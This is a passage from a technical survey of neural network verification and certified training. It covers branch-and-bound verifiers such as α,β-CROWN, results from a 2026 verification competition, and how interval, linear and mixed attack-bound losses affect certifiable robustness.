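Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Ehlers's program Planet, were forms of branch and bound that differed in how they chose, split and bounded parts. When Reluplex relaxes a ReLU, it keeps only z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z ≤ u, whereas Planet uses the triangle. On the running example, Reluplex's relaxation gives 2w and Planet's gives w. Bunel and colleagues sped up verification by almost two orders of magnitude by recombining such components and improving the splits.

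#### Linear bounds in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, uses linear bound propagation (CROWN). The method encloses each nonlinearity between two straight lines and works backwards from the output, replacing each layer by its lines until only the network's input remains. The result is a linear function of x that bounds the output over the whole part, and its extreme value over a box is easy to compute. Li and colleagues compare the cost to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

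For a ReLU whose state is uncertain, the upper line is the top of the triangle, but the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. In the running example, a slope of 1 for the left-hand unit and 0 for the other gives a lower bound of wx, which goes down to −w. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a method that includes the conditions imposed by neuron splits in the bound calculation.

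#### Splitting inputs or neurons

Cutting the input region into smaller boxes works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 input ranges of a small colour photograph would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so a verifier can cut only a few of those ranges.

The choice of which range to cut also matters. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The first cuts the longest side of the box. The second cuts along the input i for which |aᵢ|·(uᵢ − lᵢ) is largest, where aᵢ is the slope of the linear bound in that input and uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of its range. They usually prefer the second rule because it picks the input with the most influence on the bound, but it does not always help. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

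For images, verifiers usually split on neurons, dividing the region by the sign of one hidden unit's input so that the unit is linear on each side. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that splitting on neurons handles convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods often failed. In the running example, the two kinds of split are the same because cutting at x = 0 also fixes the state of both units.

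α,β-CROWN starts with the steps that take less computation. It first runs an attack, then computes bounds once over the whole region, and starts branch and bound only if neither decides the property. It also repeats the attack on the smaller parts of the region, where counterexamples can be easier to find.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, stops after the attack and the unsplit bounds. On the main set of questions, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. So attacks find most of the known counterexamples, and the computationally intensive search mainly produces proofs.

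Much of the recent progress comes from making each split more effective. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the portion of a part already known to be safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. Its developers say that this cuts the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

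### Listing every linear piece

A verifier can also compute the exact set of outputs a ReLU network produces from the input region. It represents the region as a polyhedron and passes it through the network layer by layer. The linear part of each layer maps one polyhedron exactly to another. At each ReLU, the verifier checks whether the unit's input takes both positive and negative values on the polyhedron. If so, it splits the polyhedron where that input is zero and sets the unit's output to zero on the negative side. After the last layer, there is one polyhedron for each linear piece of the network, and the verifier uses a linear program to compare each with the allowed set Y.

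Enumeration splits the running example into two pieces, with output −wx on [−1, 0] and wx on [0, 1]. It also finds every unsafe input, which the other methods do not attempt. With w = 2, those are the inputs with |x| above 0.75. Knowing the full unsafe set lets a designer repair a network or restrict its use more precisely than a single counterexample would.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, nnenum and NNV, work this way. They represent each polyhedron as a star set, which is a centre point plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear constraints on the weights. Both try faster approximations first and enumerate the pieces exactly only when those fail, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

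On the small ACAS Xu networks, nnenum answered 183 of 186 questions. It did much worse on the logic-puzzle networks, where it proved the property for only 3 of the 50 networks on which it holds, while five other tools proved all 50. A verifier has to consider a great many combinations of inputs on those networks, so they are probably close to the worst case for listing pieces.

### What "exact" means in practice

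For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons has to end eventually. There are finitely many units, and once each has a fixed state, the remaining problem is linear and linear programming can settle it. This is the sense in which PyRAT, another leading verifier, promises a true or false result for ReLU networks "given enough time". The time needed can be exponential, so in practice every tool works under a limit. (Exactness here also refers to the mathematics of the network, and most tools calculate with rounded numbers.)

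Splitting the input region does not have the same guarantee, and a smooth function such as sine cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces. The difficulty arises when the violation is exactly zero at some permitted input. Lyapunov conditions always have such a point, because V(x) and V(g(x)) are both zero at the resting point.

Take V(x) = x², g(x) = x/2 and κ = 0.1. The condition is

0.25x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0

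which is obviously true. But suppose a verifier bounds the two terms separately on the interval [0, r]. The first is at most 0.25r², and the amount subtracted may be as little as 0, so the bound is 0.25r². That is positive however small r is. Enclosing each square between straight lines does not solve the problem either. After every split, the piece that touches zero is still open, and the procedure never finishes.

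Li and colleagues deal with this by allowing a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in their example. Any piece with r below 0.002 then passes, and the search ends. The proof no longer shows that V decreases very close to the resting point, so the designer needs a separate argument there. The 80 quadrotor questions in the 2026 competition exclude the resting point by covering only rings of states with V(x) between two positive levels.

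Solvers such as dReal, which handle formulas containing functions like sine and the exponential, build the tolerance into their answers. They are δ-complete, meaning that for a chosen δ > 0 they report either that the constraints have no solution or that the constraints would have one if each were loosened by δ. When the constraints describe a counterexample, the first answer proves that the property holds, while the second shows only that it might fail. With w = 1.5, the running example satisfies its property, but a solver with δ = 0.01 may still return x = 1, because the output there is exactly 1.5 and would violate a limit of 1.49.

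Researchers in control theory have often used dReal to verify neural controllers. Li and colleagues argue that general solvers like dReal scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Several of these researchers also develop α,β-CROWN, a rival tool, so they are not neutral, but the competition results do favour programs that run on graphics processors.

### Results of the 2026 competition

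The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Ladner and colleagues rank the tools by a score that gives every benchmark equal weight. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The table shows how many main-track questions some of the 13 tools answered correctly. Its last column gives the number each answered correctly on a benchmark of hard networks from certified training.

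| Tool | Place | Answered, of 3,373 | Share | Hard networks, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 33 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 20 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 3 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 11 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT was second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it combines most of the techniques described above. Its result suggests that a small team can now build a strong verifier from published methods much faster than before.

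The 94% depends on the choice of questions and does not estimate how often verification succeeds on an arbitrary network. Nearly a third of the questions concern small text classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those but only 91% of the rest. However, the designers of some image benchmarks removed the questions that simple bounds could settle, so the tools would do better on a random sample of images from the same data.

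The original test case, ACAS Xu, is now easy to verify. Three tools answered all 186 of its questions, including the rule on strong turns that Reluplex had failed to decide. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs in the results, which appear to concern the rule that once took four and a half days.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow changes to only a few pixels. The quadrotor benchmark's network has 275 parameters, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it, though both answered all 80 questions.

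Vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, were harder. α,β-CROWN answered 123 of 200 questions about two versions with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had filtered out almost every question with a known counterexample, so a tool that always output "holds" would have scored just as well. It is therefore unclear from this result whether ACT has a better method or an error.

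The networks whose properties were hardest to prove included six image classifiers from certified training, which minimises a loss computed from a verifier's bounds. Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, chose ten questions per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in an earlier run. In that run, it had failed to settle 18 of the 60 questions within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes, it proved 27 properties and found 11 counterexamples, leaving 22 questions open. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so bounds without splitting were never enough to prove a property. α,β-CROWN still came first, although the selection made the test harder for it in particular.

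Verifier timeouts also make trained networks hard to compare. Two of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the wider one 60.28%. These figures count an image as not certified if the verifier timed out on it, which happened for 6.58% of the images with the narrower network and 14.33% with the wider one. With unlimited time, the narrower network's certified accuracy would be between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider one's between 60.3% and 74.6%, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

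## Training on guaranteed bounds, and why tighter bounds can train worse

A network can resist attacks well and still be hard to certify. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on attacked images. Attacks with a radius of 0.3 failed on 91.0% of the test images, but the best of five fast bounding methods could prove robustness for only 11.9%. When they trained the same kind of network on a loss computed from bounds, they could prove robustness for 69.8% to 86.8% of the images, depending on the bound.

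This is certified training, in which gradient descent lowers a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss. The 86.8% came from the loosest of the five bounds, although one would expect the tightest to work best because it is closest to the worst-case loss.

### Interval bounds

For a layer that computes W·z + b, IBP is simplest to calculate if we describe each neuron's interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width:

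μ_new = W·μ + b

r_new = |W|·r

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Each input can move the output by at most its radius times the size of its weight, and the rule assumes that all inputs push the output in the same direction. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so an input interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) turned these rules into a practical training method. Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

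In the running example, each hidden unit's output lies in [0, 1], an interval with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. For positive w, the interval for the weighted sum of the two outputs has centre w and radius w, so its upper bound is 2w, twice the true maximum. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that later layers start from intervals that are already too wide and widen them further.

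### Linear bounds

For a ReLU whose input t lies between a negative l and a positive u, CROWN uses these two lines:

α·t ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l)

The upper line has slope u/(u − l). The lower line αt can have any slope α from 0 to 1, but in training, researchers usually set α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the two lines.

To bound an output from above, CROWN works backwards and replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. In the example, for positive w, the calculation is

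f(x) ≤ w·(x + 1)/2 + w·(1 − x)/2 = w

The x terms cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum.

Every line depends on l and u, so each hidden neuron needs its own bounds before CROWN can bound the output. Full CROWN computes them with a separate backward calculation for every hidden neuron. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, estimate that this takes about L·n times as long as an ordinary pass through a network with L layers of n neurons. With five layers of 1,000 neurons, it would take about 5,000 times as long.

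### From bounds to a loss

To train a classifier on its bounds, Gowal's team computes the cross-entropy from worst-case scores, using the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bound of every other score. For example, if a network with three classes gives an image the scores 3, 0.5 and 0.75, and the first class is correct, the ordinary loss is 0.17. If the bounds on those scores over the region are [2, 4], [0, 1] and [−1, 2.5], the worst-case scores are 2, 1 and 2.5, and the loss is 1.10. Cross-entropy rises when a wrong score rises or the correct one falls, so no image in the region can have a loss above 1.10.

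The bounds are tighter if one bounds the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct score is 3h and a wrong one is 2h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 1. Separate intervals allow the correct score to be 0 while the wrong one is 2. The difference is just h, however, which is never negative. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the subtraction for this reason, and report a small but consistent gain. Their full loss is

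L = κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

where κ sets how much accuracy on unaltered images counts.

Gradient descent can lower this loss because the bounds are computed with the same kinds of operation as the outputs: multiplication, addition, absolute values and maxima. Each has a slope except at isolated points, and the chain rule combines the slopes. Linear bounds also require dividing by u − l, which works as long as u is larger than l. By the rule for the radius, a small increase in a weight's size increases the output's radius by that amount times the radius of the corresponding input. Training therefore tends to narrow the intervals by shrinking weights, especially those attached to neurons with wide intervals.

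In the running example, training on the interval bound makes the network less accurate. Suppose training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ·max(0, 2w − 1.5). If the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the mean squared error is (w − 1.2)²/3, and the total loss is smallest at w = 1.2 − 3λ until λ reaches 0.15. For larger λ, the minimum stays at w = 0.75, where the interval bound 2w is exactly 1.5 and the penalty is zero. The network is then safe, but its output at x = 1 is 0.75, while the target is 1.2. The safety property holds for any w up to 1.5. With the linear bound, the penalty is λ·max(0, w − 1.5), which is zero at w = 1.2, so training returns the weight that fits the data best.

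### Why the radius starts at zero

Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training. For example, a neuron might have 100 incoming weights of 0.1 or −0.1, roughly the size standard random initialisation gives. If all its inputs have radius r, its own radius before the ReLU is 10r. If its interval is [−10r, 10r], the ReLU turns it into [0, 10r], which has radius 5r. After four such layers the radius is 625 times as large as at the input, and the worst-case scores contain almost no information about the image.

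Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius ε of 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and raise it slowly to its final value. The intervals are narrow at first, and the weights have time to adjust as the intervals widen. This schedule was necessary in their tests. They also start with κ = 1 and reduce it to 1/2, so that the network first learns to classify and only later to be provably robust. Training with a final radius larger than the one used in the tests sometimes helps.

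The schedule makes training slower and harder to tune. Zhang's team found that training on interval bounds alone often diverged. Early schedules raised the radius over hundreds of passes through the data. Kaulen and colleagues credit work from 2021 with shortening this phase by using special initial weights, an extra regularisation term and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network.

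### Networks adapt to the bound

Interval training works as well as it does because training changes the network until the intervals fit. The running example cannot adapt in this way, since it has only one weight. But one more hidden unit is enough. With p and q for the outputs of the two original units, let

f(x) = 1.2 − 1.2·ReLU(1 − p − q)

On [−1, 1] this equals 1.2|x|, which fits the data. Interval arithmetic puts p and q in [0, 1], the new unit's input in [−1, 1] and its output in [0, 1], so the bound on f is 1.2, the true maximum. The same function can therefore have a loose interval bound in one network and an exact one in another. Baader and others proved in 2020 that networks certified by intervals can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites both that result and a later one showing that robustness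 certified by intervals has fundamental limits.

Gowal and colleagues measured how far real networks adapt to interval bounds by comparing those bounds with a much slower check based on mixed-integer programming. On digits at radius 0.3, intervals certified 91.8% of the test images and the slower check certified 92.0%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.6% and 32.0% at radius 8/255, but 44.1% and 50.0% at 2/255. Gowal's team told Zhang and colleagues that the 8/255 network needed an additional attack loss. Without it, intervals certified only 26.5%. For a small network, one pass through the digit data took 3.5 seconds with interval training, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method based on linear bounds.

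A network trained on interval bounds may be hard to certify with any other fast method. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on interval bounds at radius 0.3, and intervals certified 89.3% of the test images. CROWN, which is usually much tighter, certified 34.7%. Intervals can be tighter than CROWN on some networks because, when u is larger than |l|, CROWN's lower line is t, which goes down to l, while an interval's lower bound never goes below 0.

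CROWN-IBP, which Zhang's team proposed, combines the two. It computes the bounds of all hidden neurons with intervals and uses linear bounds only for the final backward calculation. That calculation takes about as many ordinary passes as there are classes, ten for CIFAR-10. The lower bound m on the margin between the correct score and another score is then a mixture:

m = β·m_linear + (1 − β)·m_interval

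Both parts are valid lower bounds, so their mixture is too. β usually falls from 1 to 0 as the radius rises, which gives training a tighter bound early on, when intervals are least useful. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose from 29.2% with intervals alone to 33.1%. At 2/255, where Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1, the best certified accuracy rose from 44.8% to 54.0%. The tighter bound helped there, but at larger radii the best results came from a schedule that ended with pure intervals.

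### The paradox

Jovanović and colleagues compared five bounds in the same setting. To measure tightness, they counted how many images each bound could certify for a normally trained digit classifier at each of 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, and used the area under the resulting curve as the tightness score. They then trained a small convolutional network with each bound, using the same architecture and a radius of 0.3, and certified each network with the bound used to train it.

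| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Free of jumps | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox uses intervals for ReLUs whose state is uncertain and exact linear expressions everywhere else. DeepZ has the same upper line as CROWN and a lower line parallel to it. Over six combinations of network and data set, IBP came first in five. The exception was a fully connected network on clothing pictures, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

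When each network is certified with the bound used to train it, a complete verifier might have proved more for some of them. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a complete verifier for every network in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. On a very small digit classifier at radius 0.3, IBP training still gave higher certified accuracy than CROWN training (77.2% against 66.7%), so the CROWN-trained network was itself worse.

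The result is odd because tighter bounds ought to have an advantage in principle. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any bound A that is strictly tighter than a bound B, meaning tighter on every network:

max over θ of certified(θ, A) ≥ max over θ of certified(θ, B)

where certified(θ, A) is the share of images that A can certify for a network with weights θ. The proof is short. Take the weights that are best for B. On that network, A certifies every image that B does and perhaps more, and the best weights for A can only be better still. An optimiser that always found the best weights would therefore never do worse with the tighter bound. Among the five, the theorem applies to hBox and IBP, since hBox is strictly tighter. It does not cover CROWN and IBP, because each is tighter on some networks. But training with hBox gave 3.1 points less than training with IBP, so gradient descent must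 have failed to find the better weights.

### Jumps in the loss

One reason tighter bounds can train worse is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. CROWN's bound jumps because of how it chooses the lower line for a ReLU. Suppose the ReLU's input t ranges from l = −1 to u. If u is 0.99, the lower line is 0, and its minimum is 0. If u is 1.01, the lower line is t, and its minimum is −1. An arbitrarily small increase in u past 1 therefore lowers the bound on this unit's output by 1, although the true minimum is 0 in both cases.

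Jovanović and colleagues illustrate the effect on training with a network that has one adjustable weight w, ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1, the true minimum. Just above w = 0 the bound drops to about 0, and then it rises with w until it reaches the true minimum again at w = 1. If training minimizes this bound starting from w = 0.3, the gradient moves w towards 0, but a step past 0 puts w on a plateau where the bound is 1 and the slope is zero. Interval bounds give the exact minimum for every w and have no jump.

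hBox jumps for another reason. If an output is the difference between two identical units, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), it is always 0. While the units' state is uncertain, hBox treats them as independent, and its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units become permanently active, the exact expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. A large network has thousands of units that can cause such jumps, and gradients give no warning of them.

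Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps by deliberately loosening IBP. In one version, they widened each interval by 1 at both ends before every ReLU. In others, they widened each end by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the bound changed, so these intervals were never wider than those of the first version. Certified accuracy on digits was 80.0% without jumps, 81.8% with few jumps, and 57.0% with a thousand times as many, although the intervals in the last two cases were about equally tight. When they halved the widening, the extra jumps lowered certified accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is better evidence than the table of five bounds, which differ in many other ways, and it suggests that jumps do serious harm only when they are large.

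### Sensitivity

DeepZ has no jumps but did worst of all, so there must be a second obstacle, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. Suppose training moves the first-layer weights a distance δ along the gradient. With intervals, each bound is a piecewise linear function of δ, because later layers only add, multiply by fixed weights and cut off at zero. With DeepZ or CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) also depends on δ, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree grows with every layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. The real curves may be much simpler, but functions of high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. In one of their experiments, DeepZ's bound was tighter than the interval bound all along the search direction, yet gradient descent on it stopped at a worse value.

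Jovanović's team tried to remove the unwelcome property from tight bounds by systematically combining different upper and lower lines and discarding the invalid combinations. Fixing one property usually made another worse. For example, if CROWN always uses the line t, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where u passes 0. Using t even for inactive units removes that jump too, but makes the bound much looser. None of the new bounds trained better than IBP.

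Zhang and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation, that linear bounds over-regularise the network by restricting its weights too much. In a digit classifier trained on an older kind of linear bound, the second layer's weights grew until the radius reached about 0.2, then began to shrink as the error rose. Over-regularisation may be a consequence of poor optimisation rather than a separate cause.

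### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima are the problem, one can keep the tight bound and smooth the loss. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at the current weights θ with its average over randomly disturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ

They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order if L does not grow too fast, and that its local minima are shallower. In the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, the average at w = 0 is about 0.5, halfway across the jump, and the loss now slopes from one side to the other. For one small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

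Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the team tested two approximations. The first, PGPE, draws 128 random changes to the weights and tries each with a plus and a minus sign. It then moves the weights towards the changes that lowered the loss. It needs no gradients, so it can also train on bounds that have none. The table shows certified accuracy for networks with 5,200 to 6,800 parameters. (The paper calls the linear bound DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

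| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, which is consistent with the theorem. But this reversal is partly because IBP does worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients. CROWN with PGPE beats IBP with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii, and by about a point at most. Some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs, for networks thousands of times smaller than those in current use.

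The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. It allowed the team to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 281,000 parameters at radius 2/255. IBP reached 45.4%, CROWN without smoothing 53.2% and CROWN with RGS 54.9%. On this larger network, the tighter bound, CROWN, beat IBP by 7.8 points even without smoothing, and RGS added another 1.7. Whether tighter bounds train worse depends on the radius and the network, so a single ranking of bounds would be misleading.

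RGS averages gradients, which cannot reveal a jump in the loss because the slope on either side is unaffected by it. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not in general recover the gradient of the smoothed loss, yet it matched or beat PGPE on two of the three tasks where they compared them. Perhaps the jumps contribute less to the paradox than the local minima do, at least in these networks. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether the paradox has other causes.

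At large radii, smoothing was not enough for CROWN to match IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. Starting from the IBP network's weights raised CROWN's result to 29.3%, barely above IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that CROWN regularises too little here. A large radius leaves many more ReLUs with inputs that could be either positive or negative, and the network may need the stronger regularisation of interval bounds to remain easy to verify. This is almost the opposite of Zhang's conjecture, and neither team has settled the question.

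Training time is the other limit. The team reports that training the 281,000-parameter network takes roughly 350 hours of processor time with CROWN and RGS, against one hour with IBP. RGS only doubles the training time, and the rest of the increase comes from CROWN itself. A standard network with 17 million parameters was too large to train this way. Trained with plain IBP, it certified 56.0% at radius 2/255, less than the 59.3% that CROWN and RGS achieved with 1.25 million parameters.

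Interval bounds remain the usual choice for training image classifiers. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods have IBP at their core, although most now combine it with attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the use of IBP to how well it can be optimised, and notes that complete verifiers tend to use tighter bounds. But Koller and others (2025) trained networks by propagating sets that are tighter than boxes, and researchers also train small control networks on the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain are fully differentiable.

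## Mixing attack losses with bound losses before a complete check

Training on interval bounds produces networks that are easy to certify but not very accurate. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network in two ways on CIFAR-10, for a radius of 2/255. The network trained on interval bounds classified 67.5% of the test images correctly, and a complete verifier proved it robust on 56.0%. Attacks failed on 56.1%, so a better verifier could have certified almost no more images. The network trained on attacks classified 88.7% correctly and withstood attacks on 72.4%. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

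The best ReLU image classifiers now come from training with a loss that combines an attack with interval bounds and lies between the attack loss and the bound loss. This loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so in practice its value can't be used to prove anything about the network. A complete verifier provides the proof after training, so the loss only has to produce an accurate network that the verifier can handle.

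In the running example, suppose that training minimises

(w − 1.2)² + α·max(0, 2w − 1.5) + (1 − α)·max(0, w − 1.5)

The first term is the squared error at x = 1. The second term contains the bound loss, computed from the interval bound 2w. The third contains the attack loss, assuming the attack finds x = 1, where the output is w. For w between 0.75 and 1.5, the attack loss is zero and the bound loss has slope 2, so the minimum is at w = 1.2 − α if α is below 0.45. With α = 0.1, training returns w = 1.1.

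The interval bound for this network is 2.2, above the limit of 1.5, so the bound used in training cannot prove the property. The true maximum is 1.1, and a complete verifier proves the property after one split, at x = 0. Training on the bound loss alone (α = 1) would have given w = 0.75, which needs no split but fits the data badly. Training on the attack loss alone (α = 0) would have given w = 1.2, the best possible answer, because one split is enough here for any w up to 1.5. In a large network trained on attacks alone, the verifier needs far too many splits, so α has to be above zero.

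### Interval bounds on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced a method of this kind called SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions". For each training image, it does the following:

1. Run an attack over the full region of radius ε to find a point with a high loss.
2. Place a box of radius λε around that point, where λ is at most 1, and shift the box if necessary so that it stays inside the full region.
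3. Compute interval bounds over the small box only, and train on the worst-case cross-entropy that they give.

This is ordinary interval training when λ = 1, and it becomes training on attacks as λ approaches 0. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the attack finds x = 1 and the box becomes [0.8, 1]. Only one hidden unit is active there, so the interval bound equals the true maximum, w, and training returns w = 1.2. If the attack gets stuck at x = 0, the box is [−0.1, 0.1] and the bound is 0.2w. A network with w = 2 would then have a safety loss of zero even though it violates the property.

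Shrinking the input box reduces the looseness of interval bounds more than proportionally. Consider a ReLU whose input interval is centred at −1. With radius 1, the input never exceeds 0, so the output is always 0. With radius 2 the output lies in [0, 1], and with radius 4 it lies in [0, 3], so doubling the input radius triples the output radius. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones, which they observe in trained networks. Each linear layer then multiplies the radius, typically by a factor between 10 and 100.

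When the bounds are less loose, training puts less pressure on the weights to shrink, so the network can fit the data better. Müller's team compared the direction in which each training loss moves the weights with the direction that would most improve ordinary accuracy. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached an ordinary accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for the best interval-trained network published at the time.

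SABR still makes verification much easier than attack training does. A verifier may have to split on any ReLU whose state is uncertain over the region around an image. The team counted these ReLUs using interval bounds and found that they made up 65.5% of all ReLUs in a network trained on attacks, 3.7% in one trained with SABR and 1.2% in one trained on intervals.

### Mixing the two losses directly

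De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that the small box is not essential. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound loss at α = 1. SABR is expressive, with λ in the role of α. So are three simpler losses:

- MTL-IBP: α·(bound loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss)
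- CC-IBP: the cross-entropy of the mixed margins α·(bound margin) + (1 − α)·(attack margin)
- Exp-IBP: (bound loss)^α · (attack loss)^(1 − α)

The attack margin is the correct class's lead over another class at the point the attack found, and the bound margin is IBP's guaranteed lower bound on that lead.

The same α has a different effect in each formula. Suppose there are two classes, the attack margin is 2 and the bound margin is −8. The attack loss is 0.13 and the bound loss is 8.00. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.91 for MTL-IBP, 0.31 for CC-IBP and 0.19 for Exp-IBP. MTL-IBP therefore needs the smallest α for a similar result. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, they used 0.5 for all three.

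The example also shows why such a loss rarely proves robustness. As before, a worst-case loss below log 2, about 0.69, proves that the image is robust. The Exp-IBP and CC-IBP losses are below that value here, but the true worst-case loss could be anywhere from 0.13 to 8.00. An MTL-IBP loss below α·log 2 would prove robustness, because the bound loss must then be below log 2. With α = 0.004 that threshold is about 0.003, and the networks trained this way don't reach it on any test image, since interval bounds certify none of them.

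Both losses are necessary. When De Palma's team replaced the attacked image with the unaltered one and raised α to compensate, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.2% to 36.1%. The attack doesn't have to be strong, though, since a single gradient step instead of eight still gave 62.7%. At 8/255, where the bound loss has much more weight, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by less than two points.

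#### What α controls

Müller and colleagues motivated SABR as a way to bring the training loss closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma's team tested whether the α with the closest match is the best choice, and in this experiment a larger α gave higher certified accuracy. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin, which gave a much tighter estimate than IBP does. For CC-IBP at 2/255, the training loss was closest to this estimate at α = 0.003, but the sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss was smallest at α = 0.01. On the test set, raising α from 0.003 to 0.01 lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.9% to 80.0% and raised certified accuracy from 61.1% to 63.7%.

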